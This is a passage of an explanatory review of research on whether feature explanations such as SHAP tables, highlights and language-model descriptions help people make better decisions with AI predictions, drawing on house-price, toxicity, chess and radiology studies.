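People can also rate an AI's help as more useful without becoming more accurate. In the beer-review experiment, 70% of participants who saw phrases chosen by an expert rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate.

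### Who knew what

Bansal, Chen and Nicolson, each with colleagues, gave the person and the AI the same text, table or image. An AI can still help in such experiments by using that information better than the person does. Although the AI was about as accurate as people on each of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, it could help more on some than on others. It was right on many of the beer reviews and admission questions that people found hard, but on few of the book reviews they found hard.

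People gained more from the AI on tasks where it could correct more of their mistakes. Compared with people working alone, teams that saw the AI's confidence were 20.1% more accurate on admission questions, about 9% more accurate on beer reviews and 2.2% more accurate on book reviews. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even where the AI could correct more mistakes. This is only weak evidence about complementary models in general, because the tasks also differed in difficulty and in the form of the explanation.

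The meta-analyses cannot fill this gap, because none of them grouped studies by whether people could interpret the features or by how much information the model could add. The closest comparison is between studies where the AI was more accurate than people and studies where it was less accurate, though relative accuracy doesn't measure what the model could add to people's own information. When the AI was more accurate, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams beat the person by 0.74 standard deviations but fell 0.54 short of the AI. When the person was more accurate, the team outperformed both by 0.46.

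Of the experiments that compared displays, only Guo and colleagues' house-price study deliberately withheld features. It varied what the model could add, but no group saw Features X and Y under their real names. We therefore cannot tell whether plain SHAP failed to help because people could not read those rows or because SHAP tables add little to a prediction even when people can read every row.

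## Why might an explanation help a more complementary model more?

In the house-price experiment, highlighted explanations seemed to help people who used the six-feature model and hurt people who used the four-feature model. This pattern may be due to chance, but there are several reasons to expect an explanation to help people more when the model is more complementary. These reasons have different implications for a redundant model.

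### What an explanation can add at most

An explanation of a redundant model contains little new information. In the earlier invented example, a person prices houses from feature *A*, and model Q uses only *A*. Q's SHAP table therefore covers only *A*, which the person has already taken into account. Model P uses only *B*, which the person cannot interpret, so its table at least contains something new.

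*Explanations are a Means to an End*, by Guo, Ustun and Hullman, defines three quantities for checking how much an explanation could help and how much it does. Each is a difference between two average payoffs.

| Quantity | Average payoff of | Minus the average payoff of |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable value | an ideal decision-maker who sees the features | an ideal decision-maker without any information |
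| Value beyond people's decisions | an ideal decision-maker who sees the features | an ideal decision-maker who sees only people's unaided decisions |
| Effect on behaviour | people with the explanation | people without it |

The best achievable value is the same for every explanation, because an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from one. If *X* stands for the features, *Ŷ* for the prediction and *Z* for the explanation, then

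$$R(X\cup \hat Y\cup Z)=R(X\cup \hat Y)$$

A SHAP table comes from the features and the model, so someone who has the features and the prediction, and knows how they relate to prices, could already work out everything the table shows about the price. If they know that *B* is +1 and that this raises the price by 30, they learn nothing from a row that gives *B* an effect of +30. Likewise, they learn nothing from the prediction if they can see all of the model's inputs. Participants in the house-price experiment saw all six numbers, so an ideal decision-maker would have needed neither the SHAP table nor the AI. An explanation can help only people who cannot extract all the information in the features, but in practice that includes nearly everyone.

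The reanalysis of earlier experiments fits the idea of a ceiling fairly well. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, their unaided decisions contained only about a fifth of the best achievable value, and explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. Most explanations in a second task, judging the sentiment of beer and book reviews, contained almost no information that people's own decisions lacked, and the effects on accuracy in that task ranged from −2 to +1 points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that a pilot without explanations could have predicted this disappointing result. But the tasks also differ in many other ways, including how accurate people were without help.

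The ceiling can also be so high that it rules out almost nothing. For the fake reviews, the best achievable value is about 0.5, according to the published figures. With two possible answers, a fixed guess is already right at least half the time, so to gain another 0.5 the ideal decision-maker would have to be right nearly every time.

In the same paper, an analysis of chest X-rays found a best achievable value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff without any information. The radiologists' reports, reduced to simple labels, lacked nearly all of this value. The explanations from LIME, SHAP and similar methods each contained little of it on their own. To be useful, they would have had to help someone find the information in the image, but no radiologist used them, so the analysis did not test this.

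Guo, Ustun and Hullman also applied the three quantities to mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to understand a model from its internal workings. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic comments. A judge saw a prompt and text that one of the models generated in response, and had to decide whether that model was trained on toxic comments. The explanations described the model's most important internal features, which the researchers found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate patterns.

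An ideal decision-maker could get almost all of the available value from three features. The judge's accuracy did not change with one or two features, but rose by 2 points with three and by 4 points with five. It kept improving after the value an ideal decision-maker could get had stopped rising, so that value was not what limited the judge. The judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, and a person might use the same descriptions quite differently.

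A ceiling explains why an explanation has more room to help when the model is complementary, but not how a SHAP table would improve people's guesses. It also doesn't explain why highlighting would make people worse off with the four-feature model, since an ideal decision-maker can always ignore a useless explanation.

### Adding a contribution to one's own guess

People often respond to advice by moving their guess part of the way towards it. With a SHAP table, they can instead keep their guess and add the contributions of any features they had left out.

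In the P and Q example, prices equal 200 + 30*A* + 30*B*, in thousands of dollars, and the person guesses 200 + 30*A*. P's average prediction is 200, so its SHAP value for *B* is either +30 or −30. A house where both features are +1 sells for 260. The person and P both estimate 230, the person because of *A* and P because of *B*, so averaging their estimates still gives 230. Adding P's +30 for *B* to the person's guess gives the exact price, 260. The person can do this without knowing what *B* is, because the SHAP value is already in dollars.

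The table gives the mean squared error for several ways of using a prediction. It adds Model R, which uses both features and predicts every price exactly.

| What the person does | P (uses *B*) | Q (uses *A*) | R (uses both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first guess | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Copies the prediction | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Averages the guess and the prediction | 450 | 900 | 225 |
| Adds every SHAP value to the guess | 0 | 1,800 | 900 |
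| Adds only the value for *B* | 0 | 900 | 0 |

If a SHAP table leads someone to add when they would otherwise have averaged, their squared error falls from 450 to 0 with P, the complementary model, and rises from 900 to 1,800 with Q, the redundant one. The error rises with Q because its value for *A* is already in the guess, so adding it counts *A* twice. The highlighted groups show the same pattern of gains with the complementary model and losses with the redundant one.

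R is closer to the six-feature model, which used readable and unreadable features together. With R, a person has to know which rows to add. Adding only the value for *B* removes the whole error, but adding every row leaves it at 900. Highlighting could help by marking the right rows. A plain SHAP table does not mark them, which might explain why it made so little difference. But the person could do just as well by copying R, so adding is better than copying only when the person has information the model lacks.

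This account is so far only reasoning. None of the studies discussed here tested whether people add the contributions of features they cannot read.

### When adding goes wrong

The example assumes that *A* and *B* are unrelated. In real data they often go together, and then part of *B*'s contribution is already in the person's guess. Suppose the correlation between them is ρ. Someone with experience of the market will have noticed that houses with a high *A* sell for more than *A* alone would justify, and will guess 200 + 30(1 + ρ)*A*. P learns the same kind of lesson about *B* from its training data and predicts 200 + 30(1 + ρ)*B*. Adding P's contribution to the guess then gives a mean squared error of

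$$1800\,\rho^2(1+\rho)$$

| Correlation between *A* and *B* | First guess | Average with P | Add P's value for *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 450 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 864 | 346 | 86 |
| 0.33 | 800 | 267 | 267 |
| 0.5 | 675 | 169 | 675 |
| 0.8 | 324 | 32 | 2,074 |

Averaging is better than adding when the correlation is above one third, and adding is worse than ignoring the model when it is above one half. Features X and Y probably had this problem. Feature X, the year of remodelling, was closely related to the year of construction, which participants could read.

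A feature's SHAP value can mix information that is new to the person with information they already have. In Guo and colleagues' formula, the model's expected prediction given some features depends on what those features suggest about the others. Some credit therefore shifts between correlated features, so the row for Feature Y can include part of the effect of living area.

Adding P's contribution doesn't correct systematic mistakes. If the person's guesses are all 40 too high, they are still 40 too high after the addition, with a squared error of 1,600. Averaging with P halves the bias and lowers the squared error to 850. Much of the improvement in the house-price experiment seems to have come from correcting systematic mistakes, so pure adding would have been a poor strategy there.

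The result of adding P's contributions also depends on the reference used to compute the SHAP values. The contributions are ±30 when the reference is an average house. If the reference is instead a house where *B* is −1, they become 60 and 0, and a person who adds them ends up 30 too high on every house. The predictions are the same in both cases, and both sets of SHAP values are correct.

### Do people average or add?

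Researchers use the "weight of advice" to measure how far people follow advice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), the weight is 1 if a person's final answer matches the model's prediction and 0.5 if they average the prediction with their first answer. In an experiment where 69 people each made 32 forecasts, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found average weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert, both close to an even split. Mean errors fell by 34% to 41% in the three parts of the experiment.

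The closest test of adding one's own knowledge to a model's prediction comes from *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, in which participants forecast demand for 20 products. They tended to take a weighted average of their own forecast and an algorithm's, which raised their error by 20% to 61%. In a later experiment, the researchers encouraged people to start from the algorithm's forecast and change it only because of private information, and error fell by 34%.

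That result shows that people can learn to add missing information instead of averaging, and that doing so can help a lot. But the missing information was their own, so they presumably had some idea what it meant for demand. When people cannot interpret a feature, they have to rely on the model for the size of the adjustment.

In the house-price experiment, most people cannot have revised their guesses only by adding the contributions of Features X and Y. With highlights and the six-feature model, final guesses differed from first guesses by an average of 40.4% of the sale price, and a quarter of the revisions exceeded 49%. In the published screenshots, the two features' combined contribution was much smaller, about 14% of the prediction on one screen and 1% on another. The largest revisions were probably responses to the prediction itself, although some people may have added the contributions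 as a smaller correction.

### A cue for when to defer

An explanation could also help someone decide when to trust the model over their own judgement. This would not work in the original P example, because the person and P are each wrong by 30 on every house. Suppose instead that *B* raises or lowers the price by 60 on half of the houses and has no effect on the rest. The person is then exactly right on half of the houses and wrong by 60 on the others. P, which ignores *A*, is still wrong by 30 on every house.

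P's SHAP value for *B* shows which kind of house this is. If the person copies P when the value is large and keeps their own guess when it is zero, the mean squared error is 450, compared with 1,800 for the person alone, 900 for P alone and 675 for an average of the two. The person only needs to understand that a large value in a row they cannot interpret means the model used something they could not. Q never uses *B*, so a person following the same rule would never defer to it.

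People can use an AI's confidence as a cue when it is informative enough. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, showed 110 people short animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours had the most. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own answer. Four versions of the AI were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A fifth version was less accurate, but its confidence was very informative.

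The second column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% means confidence didn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The last column applies Li and Steyvers' formula for an ideal decision-maker, here one who is right 55% of the time without help and equally sure of every answer.

| AI's accuracy | Right answer has higher confidence | People alone | People with the AI | Ideal decision-maker |
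|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% | 77% |

Among the equally accurate AIs, more informative confidence raised the final accuracy from 67% to 78%. The less accurate AI with informative confidence also helped people more than three of the more accurate ones. In every row, people came within about 4 points of the ideal decision-maker, and in two rows they slightly exceeded it. They could exceed it because people are surer of some answers than of others, which the simple version of the formula leaves out.

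The comparison with SHAP is only partial, because a confidence score is direct evidence about whether the AI is right on a given case, while a large SHAP value shows only that the model relied heavily on a feature. Li and Steyvers' participants also saw the correct answer after each of 100 animations, so they could learn what the confidence scores meant. The experiment varied the cue but not the information behind the AI's answers, so it does not test whether a cue helps more with a more complementary model.

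The highlights in the house-price experiment may have been a better cue than the SHAP values. Guo and colleagues highlighted a feature only if the complementary information it supplied was worth at least $0.25 of a participant's bonus, which corresponds to 750 million squared dollars. The average complementary value of a whole prediction was lower, at 650 million for the six-feature model and 370 million for the four-feature model. Highlights should therefore have appeared mainly on houses where the model's prediction had more complementary value than usual, and more often with the six-feature model. We can't be sure without knowing how often they appeared.

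If people treated highlights as a reason to defer to the model, they may have treated a lack of highlights as a reason to keep their own guess. With the four-feature model, they would probably have done better by copying the model, because it could correct systematic errors even though it added little new information. Deferring only when there were highlights can therefore explain a loss with this less complementary model too.

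A cue about the information a person lacks might work better than one about the AI's quality. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people underused confident AI predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information and less because they doubted the AI. Seeing that a feature they cannot interpret contributed a lot to a prediction could remind people that their own information is incomplete, but this effect is untested.

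Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's results also raise the question of whether a person is needed to act on the cue. The best policy in their study let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the uncertain ones to people who saw its prediction. But showing those people the prediction brought only a negligible benefit.

### Can a contribution help if nobody can check it?

Two arguments from research on explanations suggest that a dollar amount beside "Feature Y" should be useless. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) argues that an explanation leads to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a maze. If the AI only claims that there is a way through, the person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check it in seconds, accept it if it works, and spend effort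 only where it fails. The team can then do better than either member alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

Lists of feature contributions rarely let a person check whether a model's answer is correct. A person can see that the model gave weight to a defendant's age but still cannot check whether the defendant will reoffend. At best, Fok and Weld say, such a list exposes an obvious flaw, as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But wrong answers often rest on plausible reasons, so the list seldom reveals a flaw. When it does, the answer may still be correct, and the person may reject it because the reasons look bad. Someone who correctly rejects an answer must still solve the problem alone.

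Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 combinations of study and task. They credit explanations with complementary performance only where people could check the answer, as in mazes and trivia questions. In three other cases, teams did better than either member alone, but they also did so without explanations. This is strong evidence against expecting much from SHAP tables in general. It is weaker evidence about why they fail, because predicting crime or illness also involves more chance than tasks with checkable answers.

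The other argument, which Fok and Weld attribute to Chen, Feng, Sharma and Tan, is that explanations depend on human intuition. An explanation can improve decisions by revealing a model's errors or by helping people discover something new, and on this view both require people to already know something about the task. To judge a highlighted region on a prostate scan, for example, a doctor has to know where the prostate is and that dark areas can indicate a tumour, but nobody has comparable knowledge about Feature Y.

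*Explanations are a Means to an End* reaches a similar conclusion for an extreme case. Someone who knows nothing about how the features or the model's predictions relate to the outcome has no basis for judging the prediction or the explanation. An explanation could help them only if it directly contained information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

Both arguments apply only partly to a contribution in dollars. In the P example, the person removes the whole error without verifying anything, because they combine part of the prediction with their own guess instead of accepting or rejecting it. Fok and Weld's argument is most convincing when the person has to choose between two answers, but a price can also fall between or outside them. The person also needs no intuition about *B*, because the model has already converted it into dollars, but they do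 need to know that their own guess leaves *B* out.

They must also have some reason to believe the number. If P wrongly gave *B* an effect of +60, the person would add 60 without noticing the error. When a feature is unreadable, people need other evidence that the model is reliable, such as its past performance. Guo, Ustun and Hullman make a related point when they reject verifiability as a general requirement. A summary of a model's accuracy proves nothing about the case at hand, but it can still help people decide how much to rely on the model and how much on their own knowledge.

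The house-price results do not refute Fok and Weld's claim, which is about complementary performance. The group that improved most was probably still less accurate than the AI. An explanation that nobody can check might reduce a person's error by a further point without making the person and the model together more accurate than the model alone.

### More attention, or more trust

The highlights might also have helped without conveying any information. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, some participants saw heatmaps that highlighted randomly chosen words. According to the reanalysis in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, random heatmaps raised accuracy by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10) and real ones by 10 (7 to 13), with wide overlap between the intervals. Most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing any words highlighted. The AI was much more accurate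 than the participants, so anything that made it more convincing would have helped.

In the house-price experiment, extra trust should have helped with both models, because both were probably more accurate than the participants. It should also have brought final guesses closer to the AI's predictions. Guo and colleagues' measurements, as a percentage of the sale price, show no sign of this:

| Model and display | Average distance from the AI's prediction | Average distance from the first guess |
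|---|---|---|
| Six-feature, SHAP | 21.1% | 42.7% |
| Six-feature, highlighted | 30.3% | 40.4% |
| Four-feature, SHAP | 20.3% | 45.6% |
| Four-feature, highlighted | 20.6% | 45.8% |

A general increase in trust is an unlikely explanation, because people who saw highlights with the six-feature model ended up further from its predictions than people who saw plain SHAP. Their average distance was 30.3%. A few extreme answers seem to have inflated that average, since three quarters of the distances were below 25.3%, but with plain SHAP three quarters were below an even lower 22.2%.

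The table does not support deferring as the reason either. If people with the four-feature model had kept more of their own guesses because they saw few highlights, their final guesses should have been closer to their first ones, but they were not. However, this is an average, and people may have deferred more on some houses and less on others. The original data could show whether they revised their guesses more on houses with highlights.

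Attention is harder to rule out. The published screen for the four-feature model shows the year of construction at the top of the table. Participants had already used it, and seeing it there may have made them adjust for it again. With the six-feature model, the top row was Feature Y, which gave them nothing to reconsider. Attention alone could produce a loss with the four-feature model but not with the six-feature model, even if the highlights contained no useful information.

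A theoretical argument also supports choosing which features to highlight by how informative they are. Guo and Spiess (2026) find value in highlighting a set of features that varies with the case instead of the same set every time. (Yifan Guo is not the Guo of the house-price experiment.) But they consider details that a decision-maker can interpret and verify, so their result does not automatically extend to Feature Y.

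### An experiment to separate the explanations

A useful experiment would again give each participant one of two equally accurate models, one more complementary than the other, with some features that people could not interpret. Every participant would see the model's prediction, and the researchers would vary what else appeared on the screen. The table shows what each account predicts.

| Change to the display | If people add | If people defer | If attention or trust matters |
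|---|---|---|---|
| A true message that the model has much or little to add on this house, without dollar amounts | No effect | Helps with the more complementary model | Helps no more than a random message |
| Highlights on random rows | Worse than real highlights | Worse than real highlights | As good as real highlights |
| SHAP values with a different reference, for the same prediction | Final guesses shift by the change in the amounts | No uniform shift | No uniform shift |

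The most direct way to test whether people add the contributions is to change the reference. In the P example, choosing a house where *B* is −1 as the reference raises every contribution by 30 but leaves the predictions unchanged. People who add would raise all their guesses by 30. People who defer might also respond to the larger numbers, but they would move towards the prediction, which is sometimes below their own guess. The test would not require deception, because both tables would be correct for the reference shown on the screen.

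Future experiments should also include a group that revises its guesses without an AI, and record how often highlights appear. The number of participants would need to be chosen carefully. Guo and colleagues give standard deviations of 6.4 to 7.5 points for the error reductions in their six groups. Yet in every group, a quarter of the revisions were larger than 48% of the sale price, and a revision can change a person's error by up to its full size. Individual error reductions therefore probably varied much more than the published figures suggest, and an experiment planned from those figures could easily be too small to detect a difference of one or two points.

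## Does it help more to make the features readable?

A developer can try to turn "Feature Y" into something people understand, instead of showing them how much it contributed. A plain name may be enough. If it isn't, people might learn the pattern from examples, or a language model might describe what they have overlooked.

### Renaming and regrouping inputs

Where a feature is unreadable only because of how a developer prepared it, Zytek and colleagues propose translating it back before showing an explanation. Most of these examples come from a dataset about forests:

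| What the model uses | What a person could see |
|---|---|
| Standardised elevation: 0.784 | Elevation: 3,179 metres |
| Elevation between 2,525 and 3,192 metres | Subalpine zone |
| Three measures of sunlight, at 9 am, noon and 3 pm | Light level: high |
| Gender is female: TRUE | Gender: female |
| Average heart rate | The heart-rate trace itself |

Besides whether a feature is readable, understandable and meaningful, their taxonomy covers whether its wording is natural to its users and whether it expresses a concept they already have, such as a student's participation in a course. Some users also need to trace a feature to the raw data or know how to recalculate it. A feature can have some of these properties without others. For someone predicting a car's top speed, colour is understandable but not meaningful, while standardised horsepower is meaningful but not understandable.

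Readable names alone did not satisfy the child-welfare screeners who worked with Zytek and colleagues. The model used more than 400 features with names in ordinary language, but most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. They struggled with phrases such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE", and some features, such as whether a family received food aid, seemed unrelated to the risk to a child. Security analysts found the original network logs more useful than the features calculated from them. Satellite operators wanted to know which values were real and which the software had filled in.

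These findings concern understanding and preference, and Zytek and colleagues do not report whether anyone made better decisions with the translated features. They reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found only one that measured interpretability with users, by asking 35 people to calculate a feature's value from its definition. In another study they cite, people classified images from the parts that either other people or a model had selected as most important. The parts people selected were not necessarily more helpful.

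Translating a feature only for display does not reduce the model's accuracy, because the model still uses the untranslated feature. This can work even for principal components if the developer has the original variables. The developer can treat the step that calculates the components as part of the model, and SHAP can then divide the prediction among those variables.

Restricting the model itself to features that people find meaningful can make it less accurate. Zytek and colleagues warn that such a model cannot discover unexpected patterns, though they expect that categories based on expert knowledge can sometimes improve a model. The loss of accuracy may often be small, because features tend to overlap in what they predict. But a model that loses little accuracy can still lose much of its complementary information. In the earlier invented example, model Q is as accurate as model P but uses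 only a feature the person can read. Replacing P with Q removes everything the model could add to the person's guess.

A good label can also give people information that previously only the model could use. If participants in the house-price experiment had seen Feature Y's real name, the six-feature model would have added less to what they knew, but their final guesses might still have been better.

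Regrouping features can also hide a feature's influence. Zytek and colleagues imagine a developer of a model that predicts reoffending who hides race in a broad category called "socioeconomic factors." Suppose race adds 12 percentage points to someone's predicted risk and steady employment subtracts 10. The table shows only +2 for the category, so race seems to have had almost no influence.

### Teaching people the pattern

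Giving a feature a new name helps little when people have no word for the pattern. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught patterns through examples instead. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Its neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, called activations, and a search compares possible continuations.

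To find a concept, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations *t* moves into the preferred continuation and $z_t^-$ the activations at the same point in a worse one. They looked for a vector *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

$$v\cdot z_t^+ \geq v\cdot z_t^- \quad\text{for every } t$$

The product *v · z* measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. The concept therefore stays at least as strong under AlphaZero's plan as under the alternatives. The inequality is reversed for concepts that a plan avoids.

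Most of the vectors found this way were not useful. Schut and colleagues tested whether a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn a concept from example positions and then choose the stronger version's move in new ones. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could describe them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

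Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before attempting new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
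| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47% afterwards. Their decisions improved even though they made the later ones without AlphaZero's help and had learned no names for the concepts. Schut and colleagues themselves found the concepts hard to describe without oversimplifying them.

However, the study had only four players, so the result could easily be misleading. No other grandmasters practised without AlphaZero's solutions or studied solutions unrelated to the concepts. Schut and colleagues made the second comparison only with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions chosen for a concept than from random ones. The players may just have learned to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

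The published uncertainty also seems too small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Across the 13 concepts, players improved on eight, stayed the same on three and did worse on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. Since they can gain or lose only whole puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors from zero, instead of about seven.

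Grandmasters can also connect an unfamiliar plan to years of chess knowledge. Someone who sees Feature Y for the first time has no such knowledge, and twelve examples might not provide it.

### Describing what people have missed

A language model could point out missing information in each case, without the person needing training first. *ComplLLM*, by Kenneth Holstein and the researchers who ran the house-price experiment, presents such a system. The system takes a recommendation and a text, such as a vision model's estimate of heart disease and a radiologist's report, and lists findings in the text that could improve on the recommendation.

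The researchers use a language model, Qwen3-8B, to propose yes-or-no signals such as "enlarged heart" and mark which are present in each training text. They then use a regression to estimate how the signals and the recommendation together relate to the outcome.

For each training case, the researchers next select the smallest set of signals that most improves the decision, given the known outcome. If no signal improves it enough, they select an empty list. They train Qwen3-8B to produce these lists, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several lists and learns to favour those with higher rewards. If the selected list is not empty, the reward for a list *s* of signals that are present in the text is

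$$\text{reward}(s)=\frac{\text{payoff with } s \text{ and the recommendation}-\text{payoff with the recommendation}}{\text{the same improvement with the selected list}}$$

The numerator is the single-case version of complementary information value (ACIV). A list that includes a signal that is not in the text scores 0, and a correctly empty list scores 1.

To test ComplLLM where the missing information was known, the researchers constructed recommendations that left out two findings from radiology reports, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. ComplLLM scored 0.67 and the best alternative scored 0.42 on a measure that reaches 1 when a system identifies the missing findings in exactly the right reports. ComplLLM also listed other findings, such as pneumonia, but these did not lower its score.

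On three real tasks, the researchers estimated how accurate an ideal decision-maker could be with and without the signals:

| Task | Recommendation alone | With ComplLLM's signals |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting cardiac dysfunction | 81.9% | 83.9% |
| Judging whether a chatbot's reply is toxic | 84.7% | 87.8% |
| Predicting whether a conference accepts a paper | 62.7% | 69.2% |

On the first two tasks, a model that predicted the outcome directly, without naming any signals, did about as well as ComplLLM. This is some evidence that information can be put into words without losing much accuracy. But ComplLLM takes its signals from text that people could already read, so it cannot identify a pattern in an X-ray that the radiologist never wrote down.

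One doctor discussed three patients with the researchers and another discussed four. Both mostly found the signals consistent with their medical knowledge. One noticed that ComplLLM had missed a patient's history of heart problems. Both questioned a signal that combined no fluid around the lungs with no collapsed lung, because they saw little connection between a collapsed lung and cardiac dysfunction. Yet among ComplLLM's signals for this task, the absence of a collapsed lung improved accuracy the most. It may stand in for something else about the patient or the report.

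### Did the descriptions improve decisions?

An earlier version of *ComplLLM* claimed in its abstract only that the system recovered known information and produced plausible explanations. The current version adds a preregistered experiment in which 232 people each judged whether a chatbot's reply was toxic in 28 conversations. Participants always saw the conversation and a label from one demographic group of annotators. The correct answer was the majority view of all annotators.

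| Additional help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0 to 53.9% |
| An AI's prediction | 48.2% | 43.8 to 52.3% |
| Named features from HypotheSAEs | 48.0% | 44.0 to 51.9% |
| ComplLLM's signals | 60.9% | 56.7 to 65.1% |

HypotheSAEs finds features inside a language model and has another language model name them. The names did not help people, so readability alone was not enough. The AI's prediction did not help either, although in principle it offered more information than ComplLLM's signals. The 11-point gain with ComplLLM is the clearest evidence here that a description can improve decisions when a prediction alone does not.

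The cause of the gain is less clear. ComplLLM's signals came with a short excerpt from the conversation and a sentence explaining the pattern, while the bare prediction was one label. People may have benefited from information that the annotators missed, or from seeing the relevant passage. The selection of signals may also have suggested an answer. ComplLLM learned from lists chosen with the outcome known, and a phrase such as "promotes or condones violence" suggests a verdict.

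The low accuracy is also puzzling. In the test data, the annotators' label was right 84.7% of the time, but people who saw that label were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. On typical conversations, copying the label would have been right much more often than participants were in any of the four conditions. Perhaps the conversations in the experiment were unusually difficult. The researchers chose them at random for each participant, but may have drawn them from a set with many wrong labels, since they describe the additional help as a way to catch labeling errors.

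The benefit also varied between people. On the statistical model's scale, the average effect was 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.46 across participants. If the effects follow a normal distribution, about one person in six would do worse with the signals than without them.

### Turning SHAP values into prose

Other systems have a language model rewrite a SHAP table as a paragraph. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, point out that developers usually evaluate such systems by text quality. These paragraphs scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 in an earlier study, but in the new study they did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks involving forecasts of a household's electricity use.

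In one task, judges chose which of four ranges a forecast's error fell into. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and statistics on the model's accuracy, and 39.2% when they also had a narrative. In another task, narratives made judges worse at noticing when the model had unusual inputs. Text without useful content raised the judges' confidence too, which suggests that simply having an explanation reassured them.

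The judges were the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so these results may not apply to people. Estimating errors may also have been too hard for any benefit to show. Always choosing the most common range would have been right 48% of the time, and the judges were right less often than that with every combination of information.

However, an experiment with people points in the same direction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) found that narratives, regardless of how persuasive they were, did not meaningfully change people's accuracy compared with a prediction alone. It also found evidence that people relied more on the AI when they saw narratives, whether the AI was right or wrong.

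In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), language-model explanations did help people answer law-school admission questions. People who saw them were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only predictions and 60% for the AI alone. They also corrected more of the AI's mistakes. This fits Fok and Weld's account of when explanations help, because readers can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself. They can't do that with a paragraph that restates the contribution of Feature Y.

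### When the label is wrong

A readable description is useful only if it matches what the model uses. In ComplLLM, the same language model proposes the signals and decides which ones are present, so its mistakes can become part of the training data, a problem the researchers acknowledge. HypotheSAEs also depends on a language model to interpret features. On the toxicity task, one of its useful features was labeled "mentions 'he' or 'him' in context of another person's actions". A person reading that label cannot tell whether it is accurate or whether the feature tracks something else that tends to occur in the same conversations.

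A wrong label could be worse than none. Suppose *B*, the feature that model P uses, is whether a house is on a quiet street, and it contributes +$30,000 or −$30,000 to the price. A person who has not considered noise can add the contribution of an unnamed "Feature Y" to their guess and get the exact price. If the table instead calls the feature "large garden", the person may think they have already counted the garden and ignore the row. Their guess is then still off by $30,000, and they may be more confident in it.

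A correct label has a different advantage, because people can notice when the model's data are wrong. Someone who knows that a busy road has just opened can reject a +30 for a quiet street. Suppose the data have the wrong value of *B* for a share *e* of houses, and a share *w* of labels are wrong. Someone who adds unlabelled contributions is off by 60 whenever the data are wrong, so their mean squared error is 3,600*e*. Someone with labels might correct every data error when the label is right and ignore the row when it is wrong, for a mean squared error of 900*w*. The labels are then better when

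$$w<4e$$

If 5% of the values are wrong, labels help as long as fewer than 20% of the labels are wrong. If all the values are right, even a few wrong labels make the labelled table worse than the unlabelled one.

This calculation assumes that people add contributions they cannot interpret, which nobody has shown. If they ignore unlabelled rows, their mean squared error is 900 regardless of data quality, and labels would help unless all of them were wrong. The small effect of plain SHAP tables in the house-price experiment is some evidence that people made little use of those rows.

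None of the studies discussed here directly compares a labelled feature with the same feature unlabelled while holding its contribution and the model's prediction constant. The ComplLLM experiment comes closest, but it compared descriptions with a prediction alone, and participants could read everything the descriptions referred to.
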